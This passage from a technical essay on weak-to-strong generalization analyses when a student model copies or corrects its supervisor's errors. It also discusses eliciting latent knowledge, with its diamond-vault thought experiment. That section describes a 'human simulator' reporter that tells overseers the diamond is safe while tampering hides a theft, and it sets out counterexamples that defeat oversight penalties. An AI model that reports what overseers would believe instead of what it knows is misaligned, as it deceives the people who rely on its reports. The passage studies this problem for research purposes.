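The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. So the theory can distinguish a case where the student corrects its supervisor from one where it doesn't, although this is one dataset with a very crude supervisor.

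Whether expansion holds in the failing case depends on whether the supervisor repeats its mistakes when the input is reworded. The supervisor that ignores the word "not" calls "Paris is not in France" true, which is wrong, and "Paris lies outside France" false, which is right. These two sentences are paraphrases, so inputs the supervisor gets wrong have neighbours it gets right, and expansion can hold. The representation may still contain a direction that simulates the supervisor, and least squares will still choose it. But the resulting head gives different answers to the two sentences, so it violates the robustness assumption. Testing the student for robustness or training it to be robust can therefore exclude this head, but the theorem does not imply that ordinary training will find a robust one.

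Suppose instead that the rater has a stable misconception, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, and accepts the claim however it is phrased. Every paraphrase of the claim is then another bad input. If all the rater's errors are of this kind, no good input has a bad neighbour, so c is zero and expansion fails. A head that simulates the rater can be perfectly robust, because the rater answers every paraphrase the same way. The best available bound on the error of a student that copies every label is then α, the rater's own error rate, and expansion no longer gives a reason to expect the student to correct the rater's errors.

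A broader definition of neighbours might restore the connection. The same rater may correctly accept that damage to almost any part of the brain has effects, and one could link that claim to the denial of the misconception. But this requires the student to answer different claims consistently, and someone to know which claims must be true or false together.

Robustness is easy to check without true labels, by paraphrasing inputs and seeing whether the student's answers change. Expansion is harder to check. Lang and colleagues' procedure uses examples with true labels and a way of generating suitable neighbours, for which they used a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. An exact search for the worst group of inputs is intractable, so they used a heuristic, and the true value of c may be lower than the one they found.

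Comparing the supervisor's answers across paraphrases is a useful test that needs no true labels. If paraphrases preserve the correct answer and the supervisor never changes its answer between them, no paraphrase can turn a bad input into a good one, so c must be zero. If the supervisor does change its answers, some of its errors must depend on wording, but that alone doesn't show that expansion is large enough.

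### Overlap between the two representations

In the correction bound, the student succeeds because it does not fit some of the wrong labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) points out that this explanation omits benign overfitting, in which a large model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and is still more accurate than its supervisor on new inputs. The paper's theory covers both cases.

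In their setting, the supervisor is a linear head on its own representation, trained on true answers. The student is a linear head on a different representation, trained on the supervisor's answers. The analysis divides each representation into a principal part, whose statistics the training data capture reliably, and a remainder that has little effect on predictions for new inputs. It then compares the student with the same head trained on true answers.

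The comparison uses two matrices. Write the true answers to the n training inputs as a list, y. The matrix P_w replaces any such list with its best approximation from the supervisor's principal directions, shrunk somewhat if training penalizes large weights. P_s does the same for the student. If I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, then (I − P_w)y is the part of the truth that the supervisor misses. Applying P_s keeps only what the student can express:

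P_s(I − P_w)y

According to the theorem, the average square of the numbers in this list equals the student's average squared distance from the head trained on true answers, apart from an error that vanishes as the data grow. When the truth is decodable, this average is ‖e_in‖², the inside part of the supervisor's error from the earlier calculation. Xue and colleagues add an explanation of where the supervisor's error comes from.

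Their worked example has a true answer y that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor sees it only through a noisy coordinate,

q = √0.6 × y + √0.4 × ζ

where ζ is independent noise with variance 1, and 0.6 is the strength of the signal. The student has y itself as a coordinate. Both also have a vast number of coordinates containing faint random noise.

Training on true answers gives q a weight of √0.6, so the supervisor answers

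s = 0.6y + 0.49ζ

The supervisor understates y by 0.4y, which contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to its squared error, and adds 0.49ζ, which contributes 0.24. Its total squared error is 0.40. The student can express y but not ζ, so on new inputs it answers 0.6y and has a squared error of 0.16. The improvement is larger if only the sign matters, because the supervisor gets the sign of y wrong on about 22% of inputs and the student always gets it right.

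If the student has one more coordinate, equal to ζ, then weights of 0.6 on y and 0.49 on ζ reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and training on those answers will find those weights. The student's error returns to 0.40, and it again gets 22% of the signs wrong, even though the true answer still has its own coordinate. Adding q instead of ζ would have the same effect, because ζ is a weighted difference of q and y.

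The copyable supervisor violates none of the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem correctly predicts the failure, though the paper's main text doesn't work through this case. The part of the truth that the supervisor misses is 0.4y − 0.49ζ. With ζ among the student's principal directions, P_s leaves all of it unchanged, and its average square is 0.40.

For the student to copy its supervisor in this theory, the added coordinate must have enough variance to count as principal. If ζ were present only at a very small scale, it would belong to the remainder and the student's error would stay close to 0.16, even though ζ could still be decoded from the same representation with other weights.

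The example also shows why training loss is a poor test for copying. In both versions the student fits its training labels almost perfectly, because it can use the faint noise coordinates to memorize any part of the labels it cannot otherwise fit. On fresh inputs, its misfit is 0.24 without ζ and zero with ζ.

Xue and colleagues turn the theorem into a measure that needs no true labels. They calculate the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list, which bounds the damage for the worst possible task. They tried it in three settings:

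- 150 small transformers supervising MolBERT on molecular properties
- 22 text-embedding models supervising a stronger one on moral judgements
- 28 language models supervising Qwen-7B on three language datasets, with fine-tuning of the whole student

In each setting, the measure correlated strongly with the student's error, including where it predicted that error better than model size did. But the researchers had to choose two of the measure's parameters themselves, one that determines which directions count as principal and one that sets the amount of shrinkage.

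In the example above, the measure rises from 0.63 to 1 when ζ enters the student's representation, so it detects the danger. But it would also rise to 1 if the new coordinate were unrelated to both the task and the supervisor, and the student's error would then remain 0.16. A high value therefore shows only that the student could inherit errors on some task. Computing the measure also requires the supervisor's activations, which nobody has for a human rater.

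The theory also assumes a narrow kind of supervisor, one that is trained on true answers and errs only where its representation cannot express them. A person who has learned something false doesn't fit this description well. Such a person's error can still be divided into inside and outside parts, but P_w gives no way to predict the error.

### Errors that act like independent noise

*Discrepancies Are Virtue* (Dong et al., 2025) studies supervisors whose errors come mainly from limited training data. The weak supervisor and the strong model are both linear heads on low-dimensional sets of features, and each set can closely approximate the truth. The supervisor learns from a small number of noisy ground-truth labels, so its error is a random combination of all its features.

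What the student inherits depends on how many feature directions the two models share. Suppose that the supervisor has d_w directions, the student has d_s, and they share k of them. With N weak labels, the share of the supervisor's error that the student inherits is approximately

[k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)] / d_w

The student can express errors in the k directions it shares with the supervisor, so it copies them in full. Errors in the other directions act like random label noise, which averages out with more labels. With 100 supervisor directions, 50 student directions, 20 shared and 1,000 weak labels, the student inherits (20 + 80 × 50/1,000)/100 = 24% of the supervisor's error. With unlimited weak labels, it would still inherit 20%. If the student's features include all 100 of the supervisor's, it inherits all of the error.

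So a student that contains its supervisor's features satisfies the assumptions and gains nothing. But a supervisor with a misconception also breaks an assumption, because its error would not be mainly random variation from a small sample. Some evidence suggests that this matters for real models. Xu and colleagues split the loss of GPT-2 and Qwen students on product reviews into a systematic part and a part due to random variation, and the systematic part was much larger.

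Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a more dramatic result in a more specialized setting. The student is a linear classifier with far more features than labels. The features are Gaussian, with a few high-variance directions and many low-variance ones, and the weak labels are barely better than random guesses. The student ends up either almost perfectly accurate or no better than guessing, depending on the number of labels and the structure of the features.

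In the example of Xue and colleagues, the student can memorize a wrong label with hardly any effect on other inputs, because it spreads the error thinly across many noise coordinates. Suppose there are d such coordinates with equal variance and n training labels, and the student uses the coordinates to memorize label errors with an average square of r². On a new input, the memorized errors contribute a squared error of only about (n/d) × r². With 1,000 labels and ten million coordinates, that is one ten-thousandth of r².

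The example assumes that the number of directions, d, is much larger than n², where n is the number of labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's representation has 4,096 coordinates, or 64², so a linear head on it would meet this assumption only with far fewer than 64 labels. Fine-tuning a whole network, with billions of adjustable weights, comes closer to the theory's setting.

A supervisor-simulating direction with high variance breaks the assumption behind benign overfitting. The student can reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes with a single weight, rather than memorizing them one at a time, and that weight also reproduces them on new inputs. Variances are easy to measure, but without true labels it is hard to tell whether a high-variance direction encodes the truth, the supervisor's errors or a mixture.

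The table sets out the conditions that do the work in each proof.

| Condition | Role in the proof | In the failing case | Check without true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex set of heads | Allows a step from the student towards the truth | Holds | Yes, from the design of the head |
| Realizability | Places the truth among the functions the heads can compute | Holds | No |
| Training finds the best fit to the weak labels | Makes the student a projection of the supervisor | Holds | Partly, by testing whether more training or labels change the student |
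| Positive misfit | Sets the size of the guaranteed gain | Fails, because the misfit is zero | Yes, on fresh inputs |
| Student equals the average of its possible supervisors | Removes the residual when the heads are not convex | Holds, with no variation to average out | Only roughly, with several supervisors |
| Expansion | Connects wrongly labelled inputs to correctly labelled ones | Can hold if rewording removes the mistakes; fails if they survive it | Partly: c is zero if the supervisor never changes its answer between paraphrases |
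| Robust student | Carries correct answers across those connections | Fails if the copied mistakes depend on wording; can hold for a stable misconception | Yes, with paraphrases |
| Small P_s(I − P_w)y | Limits the error that the student inherits | Fails, because the student can express the whole error | Only a worst-case bound, and only with the supervisor's activations |
| Few shared feature directions | Makes the supervisor's errors look like noise to the student | Fails, because the student can express all the errors | Yes for a model supervisor, no for a person |
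| Errors spread over many low-variance directions | Makes memorized mistakes harmless on new inputs | Fails if the supervisor-simulating direction has high variance | Partly: variances are measurable, but not which directions carry errors |

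## How the problem relates to eliciting latent knowledge

Before the 2023 experiments, alignment researchers had described a model that could answer questions either from what it knows or from what a person would believe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it has worked out but that its trainers cannot observe. Their problem differs importantly from weak supervision because they mostly assume that the training labels are correct.

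### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

In one thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond by operating the doors and traps of a vault. A network called the predictor predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and in some of them the diamond disappears while a fake or a hacked camera hides the theft. The predicted video still shows a safe diamond, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its activations to predict that video correctly.

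To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output head that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The researchers hope the reporter will also answer correctly in situations that people don't understand.

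Two different reporters would do equally well in training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what occupies each point in space, while one of the person's variables is where the diamond is. The direct translator converts the predictor's values into the person's variables. If the predictor's variables locate the diamond in a thief's bag, the direct translator answers that it is gone. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone, and gives that answer. If the video shows a convincing fake, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

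### A tie and a strict preference

Both reporters have zero training loss on questions that people answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on this case and look for ways to make training favour the direct translator. They also point out that a single mistake in the labels would make training favour the human simulator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that answers are +1 or −1, and that training minimizes the average squared error plus λ × R, where R is a penalty on some property of the reporter, such as its complexity. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the direct translator has an error of 4p and the human simulator has none. If training could choose only between these two, it would choose the direct translator when

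λ × (R for the simulator − R for the translator) > 4p

With perfect labels, the right-hand side is zero, so the direct translator's penalty only has to be slightly lower. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs, the penalty has to be lower by more than 0.8. For comparison, a reporter that ignores its input and always outputs zero has an error of 1.

Christiano and colleagues consider labels far more accurate than those in the 2023 image experiment, where the supervisor, AlexNet, was wrong on 43% of photographs. They discuss error rates of one in a billion, for a dataset of a billion examples with no mistakes, and note that a method needing only 10,000 examples could tolerate any rate well below one in 10,000.

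Christiano and colleagues give several reasons for leaving label errors aside. AI critics could point out how a judgement might be wrong, so that people withhold doubtful labels. Trainers could recheck the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter. And a method that reliably produced the direct translator from perfect labels would probably still work with a few wrong ones, whereas without such a method even perfect labels might produce the human simulator. They acknowledge that Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* puts more weight on errors in the data. That emphasis fits weak supervision better, because the weak supervisor's labels are wrong in places that nobody can identify.

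| | Eliciting latent knowledge | Linear head on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Answers that people are confident about, assumed correct | The supervisor's answers, errors included |
| Best fit to the labels | Both reporters | Only the supervisor's answers, if a linear head can compute them |
| Form of the reporter | Any network | A weighted sum of fixed activations |
| Source of the simulated belief | The reporter can infer it from the predicted video | The representation must already contain it |
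| Main obstacle to the truth | Translation may be more complicated than simulation | The truth has a higher training loss |

The form of the reporter changes the problem almost as much as the labels do. A linear head can only add up quantities that the network has already computed, so it cannot itself infer what a person would conclude from a video. Those quantities may come from a model of people, or from other features that happen to sum to the answers a person would give.

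Christiano and colleagues discuss a related case in an appendix. A predictor that has to anticipate human behaviour probably contains a good model of people, and a reporter could reuse it. This was Christiano's main example in an earlier post, *Teaching models to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Christiano and colleagues moved away from it in the 2021 report because a flexible reporter that could not reuse the predictor's model might still build its own. A linear head cannot build its own model, so methods that stop a reporter from reusing stored beliefs are more promising for linear heads than for the reporters they consider.

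Better labels also affect a linear head differently from a flexible reporter. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a person to operate the vault, tamper with the camera on purpose and label the result, so that the training data include cases that would fool an observer. A flexible reporter can fit these labels by simulating a person who checks for every trick the operator might have thought of. A linear head that reproduces the observer's answers cannot do this, so to fit the new labels it has to move to another direction in the representation, such as the direction for the truth or for the operator's own answer.

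### Penalties on the human simulator

Most proposals try to favor the direct translator over the human simulator by penalizing something that only the simulator does. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible predictor on which it would fail, because they want a method that works however the predictor makes its predictions. A penalty can fail this test and still help in practice. When the heads are linear, some of their counterexamples no longer apply, but several of the penalties also lose their purpose.

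The direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator, except when the predictor is very detailed. The translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the exception with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while people think in terms of larger objects that move across the grid. The direct translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores rules for how objects behave, and these grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough. *ELK Proposal*, a response to the report, makes the same point more generally: the complexity of translation probably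 grows with the sophistication of the predictor, while the complexity of simulating a person stays fixed.

When the network encodes each answer along a single direction, the heads that read them have the same number of weights, so counting parameters cannot separate them. But the penalty in the pseudocode of Christiano and colleagues is the sum of the squared weights, which can differ between the two heads. If the network stores the truth as ±1 and the supervisor's answer as ±0.1, reading the truth takes a weight of 1 and reading the supervisor's answer takes a weight of 10, so the penalties are 1 and 100. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs, and true and false statements are equally common, any λ above about 0.011 makes the trained head agree with the truth wherever the two answers differ. If the two encoding strengths are swapped, no value of λ does this. The penalty therefore favours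 whichever answer the network encodes more strongly, whether or not it is true.

The human simulator may take more computation time than the direct translator, because it has to work out what a person would infer, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But the inferences needed for the training questions may be easy, and translating from an enormous predictor may require consulting many variables. Linear heads all take the same time, because each performs one multiplication per coordinate and adds up the results.

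A refinement is to also penalize the reporter for the predictor's computation, up to the activations that the reporter reads. The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it finishes the video, so the direct translator should need less of that computation than a reporter that simulates the human's answer. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a careful thief first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the hack succeeds, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen, so the simulated answer is available before the true one.

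With linear heads, this penalty becomes a preference for early layers, which could favor a direction that simulates the supervisor over one that tracks the truth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found a direction that simulates a supervisor who ignores "not". It is stronger than the general truth direction at layer 7 but not in the middle layers.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to submit proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, and it received 197. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group would penalize a reporter if another model could use the reporter's internal workings to predict human behaviour. The counterexample is a human simulator with scrambled workings, which gives the same answers but is useless for any other purpose. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating what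 the model knows, even a scrambled simulator can be simpler than a translator.

A linear head cannot scramble anything, because it consists of one list of weights. The penalty still fails if it targets the same answers that serve as training labels. Let f be the student's output and s the supervisor's answer, +1 or −1, and suppose that training minimizes

average of (f − s)² + μ × (average of f × s)²

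where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Write c for the average of f × s. The first term equals the average of f² minus 2c plus 1. For a given c, the average of f² is smallest when f = c × s, so the whole expression reduces to (1 − c)² + μc². This is smallest at c = 1/(1 + μ), and the trained student is

f = s / (1 + μ)

A larger μ shrinks the student's outputs, but its yes-or-no answers always match the supervisor's. The proposals avoid this conflict by predicting something else about people, such as how uncertain they are. But a direction that reproduces a supervisor's answers may contain no information about the supervisor's uncertainty, so the penalty could have no effect on it.

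If two situations look identical on camera but the diamond is present in only one, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center counters with a human simulator that uses the predictor's activations as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then answers as if that one were real. Its answers vary more but are no more informative. The best proposals of this kind received honourable mentions.

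Linear heads have a version of this problem. Inputs that look the same to the supervisor receive the same label. Within a group of such inputs, the student's average squared error against the label is the variance of its outputs plus the squared distance between their average and the label. The student can therefore vary its outputs with the least added error by adding something that averages to zero in the group. The part of the truth that the supervisor cannot see works once we subtract its average, but so does any unrelated quantity that the network stores, such as the weather outside the vault, and it earns the same reward.

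**Continuity.** Another proposal, which did win a prize, penalizes reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change a little. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera. If the thief does this faster and faster, at some speed the camera misses it, and a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect on the truth. A linear head's output can change by at most the size of the change in activations times the length of the weight vector. A continuity penalty that applies to all small changes is therefore another penalty on large weights, and again favours the answer that the network encodes more strongly.

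One check, for consistency, becomes harder to cheat when the reporter is linear. Suppose that a harmless-looking action secretly helps to corrupt the camera. If a plan includes this action, there is a 49% chance of tampering and, independently, a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. A person who doesn't know what the action does puts both chances at 1%. The video will show a safe diamond about half the time, and when it does, the person will think tampering and a successful vault are equally likely explanations.

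Christiano and colleagues calculate that, over many such plans, the human simulator reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time. It reports both only 0.5% of the time, compared with about 6% if the two reports were independent. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both 0.5% of the time, which fits independence. Trainers could therefore penalize a negative correlation between the two reports without knowing what happened in any particular case.

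A flexible simulator could adjust its answers to pass the check, but a pair of linear heads, one for each question, could do so only if the network already stored the adjusted answers. The check still depends on people knowing which events should be independent, and a supervisor whose mistakes create no odd correlations would pass it.

### Whether the truth is the more natural readout

One reason for optimism is that a network that predicts the vault's footage has to keep track of the diamond, so the most natural way to answer a question about the diamond may be to read off what the network has already computed. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but don't want to rely on it. For a linear head, "natural" has a fairly definite meaning, which is that the network encodes the truth more strongly than it encodes the supervisor's answers.

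How strongly a network encodes the truth relative to a person's beliefs should depend on what it was trained to predict. A vault predictor always needs the diamond's position, but it needs a person's beliefs only when that person's behaviour affects the footage. A language model learns from text that people wrote, mistakes included, so representing what people believe directly helps it predict. Christiano and colleagues raise the possibility that language models will become harder to understand as they improve, making it increasingly unclear whether the models are explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say. Burns and colleagues have a similar worry about future models. Representing a small model's errors, however, would do little to help a large model predict human text. Experiments such as those in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023)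 look for these directions in real networks.

A related argument relies on the order of training. When the predictor is weak, translation may well be the simplest way for the reporter to answer, so the reporter would start out honest, and small updates might keep it honest as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center describes this as a common view among machine-learning researchers and gave prizes to proposals based on it. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, unrelated way of making predictions. The reporter then needs a new piece of translation, and simulating a person may be easier.

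With linear heads, the argument depends on the labels. Suppose a head starts on the truth direction. If every label is correct, its loss is zero and gradient descent leaves it there. If the labels contain errors that a linear head can reproduce, gradient descent moves the head away from the truth, and with enough labels and training it ends up giving the supervisor's answers. The naturalness of a readout can therefore decide between heads with equal training loss, but it cannot by itself overcome a steady difference in loss.

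*ELK Proposal* tries to make honest translation useful to the predictor, so that it doesn't have to be the simplest option. The predictor must do part of its computation by simulating a human, who can presumably help more when given accurate information. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, suggested a counterexample in which the predictor shows the simulated human footage from imaginary extra cameras. The footage is accurate and helpful in training, but in new situations something could fool the imaginary cameras too. The simulated human would then believe the diamond is safe while the predictor represents it as stolen.

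Inspecting the network might settle the matter more directly. Christiano and colleagues consider a case in which one neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room and another represents whether a person thinks so. They suggest that researchers might tell the two apart by their relationships to other neurons. They consider this easier than a case in which the truth is a complicated function of the activations. The case in which linear heads fail is easy in this sense, because both answers are simple to read from the activations. But researchers could not tell from the weak labels and activations alone which direction represents the truth. They would also need to know, for example, that a person's belief should depend on what the camera shows and the diamond's position should not.

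### Other ways to reinterpret the network

Training could also produce wrong reporters other than the human simulator. Even if we could guarantee that the reporter only translates the predictor's internal states into words and never simulates anyone, training would still have to determine which words correspond to which states. With enough states to choose from, some wrong mappings will make all the training answers correct. One might connect the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if eggs and diamonds happened to appear together in the training examples. Similarly, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true.

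The usual reply is that more varied examples will expose accidental matches. For linear heads, we can estimate how many examples this takes. If the activations have no special arrangement, a head with 4,096 weights can fit any labels on 4,096 examples. If the labels are random, there is a 50% chance that some head fits all of them on 8,192 examples, but practically no chance on 10,000. So a head that fits many more labels than it has weights almost certainly uses something related to the labels. A more flexible reporter would need more examples to support the same conclusion.

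This reply rules out chance, but not a dictionary that connects "the diamond is in the room" to the predictor's representation of what a person believes about the diamond. A reporter that uses this dictionary is both a translator, because it accurately reads a quantity the network contains, and a human simulator. A linear head that reads the direction encoding the supervisor's answers can be such a reporter. More examples labelled by the same supervisor will only add support for the wrong dictionary.

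Another reply is to judge a dictionary by how well it fits the network's structure. Researchers could train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the network's inner workings, or follow each internal concept from the point in training where it first appears. Either method would favour a reporter that distinguishes a representation of the diamond from a representation of someone's belief about it. However, the experts would then be supervisors too, and a reporter trained on their judgements could copy their consistent mistakes. Christiano and colleagues see interpretability and training a reporter as closely related, because interpretability researchers also have to decide which of several readings of a network is correct. They argue that if someone could fully specify how to decide, the same rule could serve as a training loss for the reporter.

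## Measuring how far a student copies its supervisor

With a real supervisor, we rarely know the error well enough to calculate how much of it a linear head can express. We can still compare the trained student with its supervisor on inputs that neither trained on. Misfit and agreement (the share of questions on which the two give the same answer) require only the supervisor's labels for those inputs. Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes measures copying more directly, but identifying those mistakes requires clean labels (labels known to be correct).

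### Misfit and agreement

If the student and the supervisor both answer +1 or −1, each disagreement has a squared difference of 4, so the misfit is four times the share of disagreements. But a linear head outputs scores, so the misfit can be positive even when the two never disagree. A student that always outputs half the supervisor's answer has a misfit of 0.25, yet gives the same yes-or-no answer to every question. Penalties on large weights can shrink outputs this way, so it helps to check how often the answers agree before treating a positive misfit as a sign of correction.

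Agreement limits how much accuracy the student can gain. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ only because of the disagreements. The gain in accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − agreement, and neither can the loss. On a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If the student is right in a share r of the disagreements, then

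gain in accuracy = (1 − agreement) × (2r − 1)

Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and the student agrees with it on 92% of questions. The student scores 88% if it is right every time they disagree and 72% if it is wrong every time.

If the student agrees with its supervisor on every input, the two are equally accurate, but we can't tell from their agreement how accurate they are. As in the two worlds with the same labels, the misfit is zero whether the student copies a bad supervisor or a perfect one, however many fresh inputs we use.

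### What clean labels add

With clean labels, we can measure agreement separately on the questions the supervisor gets right and those it gets wrong. The table shows three students of the 80% accurate supervisor, each of which agrees with it on 92% of all questions.

| Agreement where the supervisor is right | Agreement where the supervisor is wrong | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 88% |
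| 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 100% | 72% |

Even the best of these students repeats 60% of the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor is right on 80% of questions, so at least 12 of the 92 percentage points of agreement must come from the 20% it gets wrong. Whenever agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must repeat some mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy when they fine-tuned whole models on weak labels, and saw signs of this imitation on the language benchmarks, the chess puzzles and the reward-model data.

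For two-way questions, one can also compare agreement with the student's own accuracy. Subtracting one from the other gives

student's accuracy − agreement = (supervisor's error rate) × (1 − 2 × share of mistakes repeated)

If a student's accuracy is higher than its agreement with the supervisor, it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

These measurements need different numbers of clean labels. The gain can be estimated by checking only the questions on which the student and supervisor disagree. In the example, checking 100 randomly chosen disagreements estimates r to within about 10 percentage points, and hence the gain to within 1.6 points. Random questions would require about 1,250 clean labels for the same precision, because the student and supervisor agree on 92% of them. But disagreements include none of the mistakes that the student repeated. Estimating the share of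 mistakes repeated to within 10 points takes about 100 of the supervisor's mistakes, which can be found by labeling about 500 random questions.

A repeated mistake may not be a copied one, because some questions mislead both models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the agreement that two models would reach if their mistakes were independent. In its simplest form, their measure is

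κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ is 0 when the student's and supervisor's mistakes are independent and 1 when the two agree perfectly. If the student is 88% accurate and the supervisor is 80% accurate, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.728. An observed agreement of 0.92 then gives κ = (0.92 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) ≈ 0.71.

Two models that learned from similar text tend to fail on the same questions, so a student can share more errors with its supervisor than independence would predict, even without copying. A better baseline is the same strong model trained on clean labels. Goel and colleagues made this comparison for 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters and students of 7–9 billion. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong model got right after training on clean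 labels, the students trained on weak labels were correct 71.9% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, as in the 2023 versions of these tasks, the students repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%, which the same model could have avoided.

Imitation also had a benefit. The students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the clean-label model got wrong, so they had probably learned some correct answers from the supervisor that they would not have learned from clean labels. They were trained with the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced, which discourages copying, so students trained only to fit the weak labels might have repeated more of the supervisor's mistakes.

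### Supervisors that a linear head can copy

Burns and colleagues came very close to the failing case in an experiment that restricted the supervisor to the first few coordinates of the student's representation. The questions came from SciQ, a dataset of science exam questions, and the representation came from a model in the GPT-4 family. Each supervisor used the first k coordinates, learned from the correct answers to 10,000 questions, and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. Varying k produced supervisors of different accuracy, all of which the student could reproduce exactly.

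Besides comparing the supervisor's errors with random ones, they combined the two by randomly flipping varying shares of the labels from the supervisor that used the first 300 coordinates.

| Errors in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Copyable: the supervisor's own mistakes | Student barely more accurate than the supervisor; agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random, at the same rate | Student much more accurate than its labels |
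| Copyable mistakes plus random flips | Student about as accurate as the supervisor before the flips |

Even in the mixture, training removed the random errors and kept most of the copyable ones. The truth probably couldn't be decoded exactly from this representation, but the prediction of zero gain doesn't depend on this, because a head that reproduces the supervisor's labels has the same accuracy as the supervisor.

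The finite number of labels and the light penalty on large weights can explain why agreement stayed below 100% when every mistake was copyable. The supervisor's labels come from a linear rule, so at least one set of student weights fits all 13,000 of them, but other weights will fit them too. The penalty favours small weights, and the student can often keep its weights smaller by also using later coordinates that help predict the labels. It will then differ from the supervisor on some new questions, especially where the supervisor's score is close to zero. With more labels and a weaker penalty, agreement should move closer to 100%.

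When labels contain both a rater's mistaken beliefs and occasional lapses, a student can beat the labels and still copy its supervisor. Suppose a rater's beliefs lead to the wrong answer on 20% of questions, and the rater also presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The labels are then correct on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of questions. A student that reproduces the rater's beliefs perfectly scores 80%, 6 points more than the labels, and agrees with 90% of them. The student has copied every mistaken belief, although both figures look like partial correction. Asking the rater the same questions again on another day would help to separate lapses from beliefs.

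### Six kinds of error at the same accuracy

The SciQ supervisors were artificial, and copying them required only that the student ignore some coordinates. Burns and colleagues therefore also compared six ways of producing weak labels on several language datasets. The labels in each comparison had the same overall accuracy, and the errors fell on

- the questions that a real weak model got wrong
- random questions
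- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- the questions that this strong model answered correctly with most confidence

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, even though they were all equally accurate. When the errors came from a real weak model, students often generalized well for a while and then began to learn the errors. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned them much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

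These students easily learned errors that depend on length, but such errors may be harder for a linear head on a fixed representation to learn. As with the supervisor that ignores "not", a head can copy a supervisor that is wrong on exactly the long questions only if the representation already encodes the product of length and truth, or something close to it. Fine-tuning the whole model can teach it to compute that product. Experiments that do this may therefore overstate how easily a head would copy a particular bias, and could understate it for a bias that the frozen representation already encodes.

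The measurements can also miss a bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that studies of weak supervision generally assume clean data for the task, whereas real supervisors and unlabelled inputs often share systematic biases, such as correlations with demographic factors or the method of data collection. Suppose a supervisor judges medical scans by the type of scanner, and the scanner type matches the correct diagnosis in 95% of cases. A student that copies this rule agrees with the supervisor on 100% of scans, and a student that has learned the correct diagnosis agrees on 95%. A modest amount of random disagreement could hide that difference. Correct labels for the other 5% would reveal it, because the copying student gets all of those scans wrong.

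### Larger students repeated fewer mistakes

In the 2023 experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, despite their greater capacity. They also agreed with their supervisors less often over all questions, on the language tasks, the chess puzzles and the reward-model data, and their loss on the weak labels was higher.

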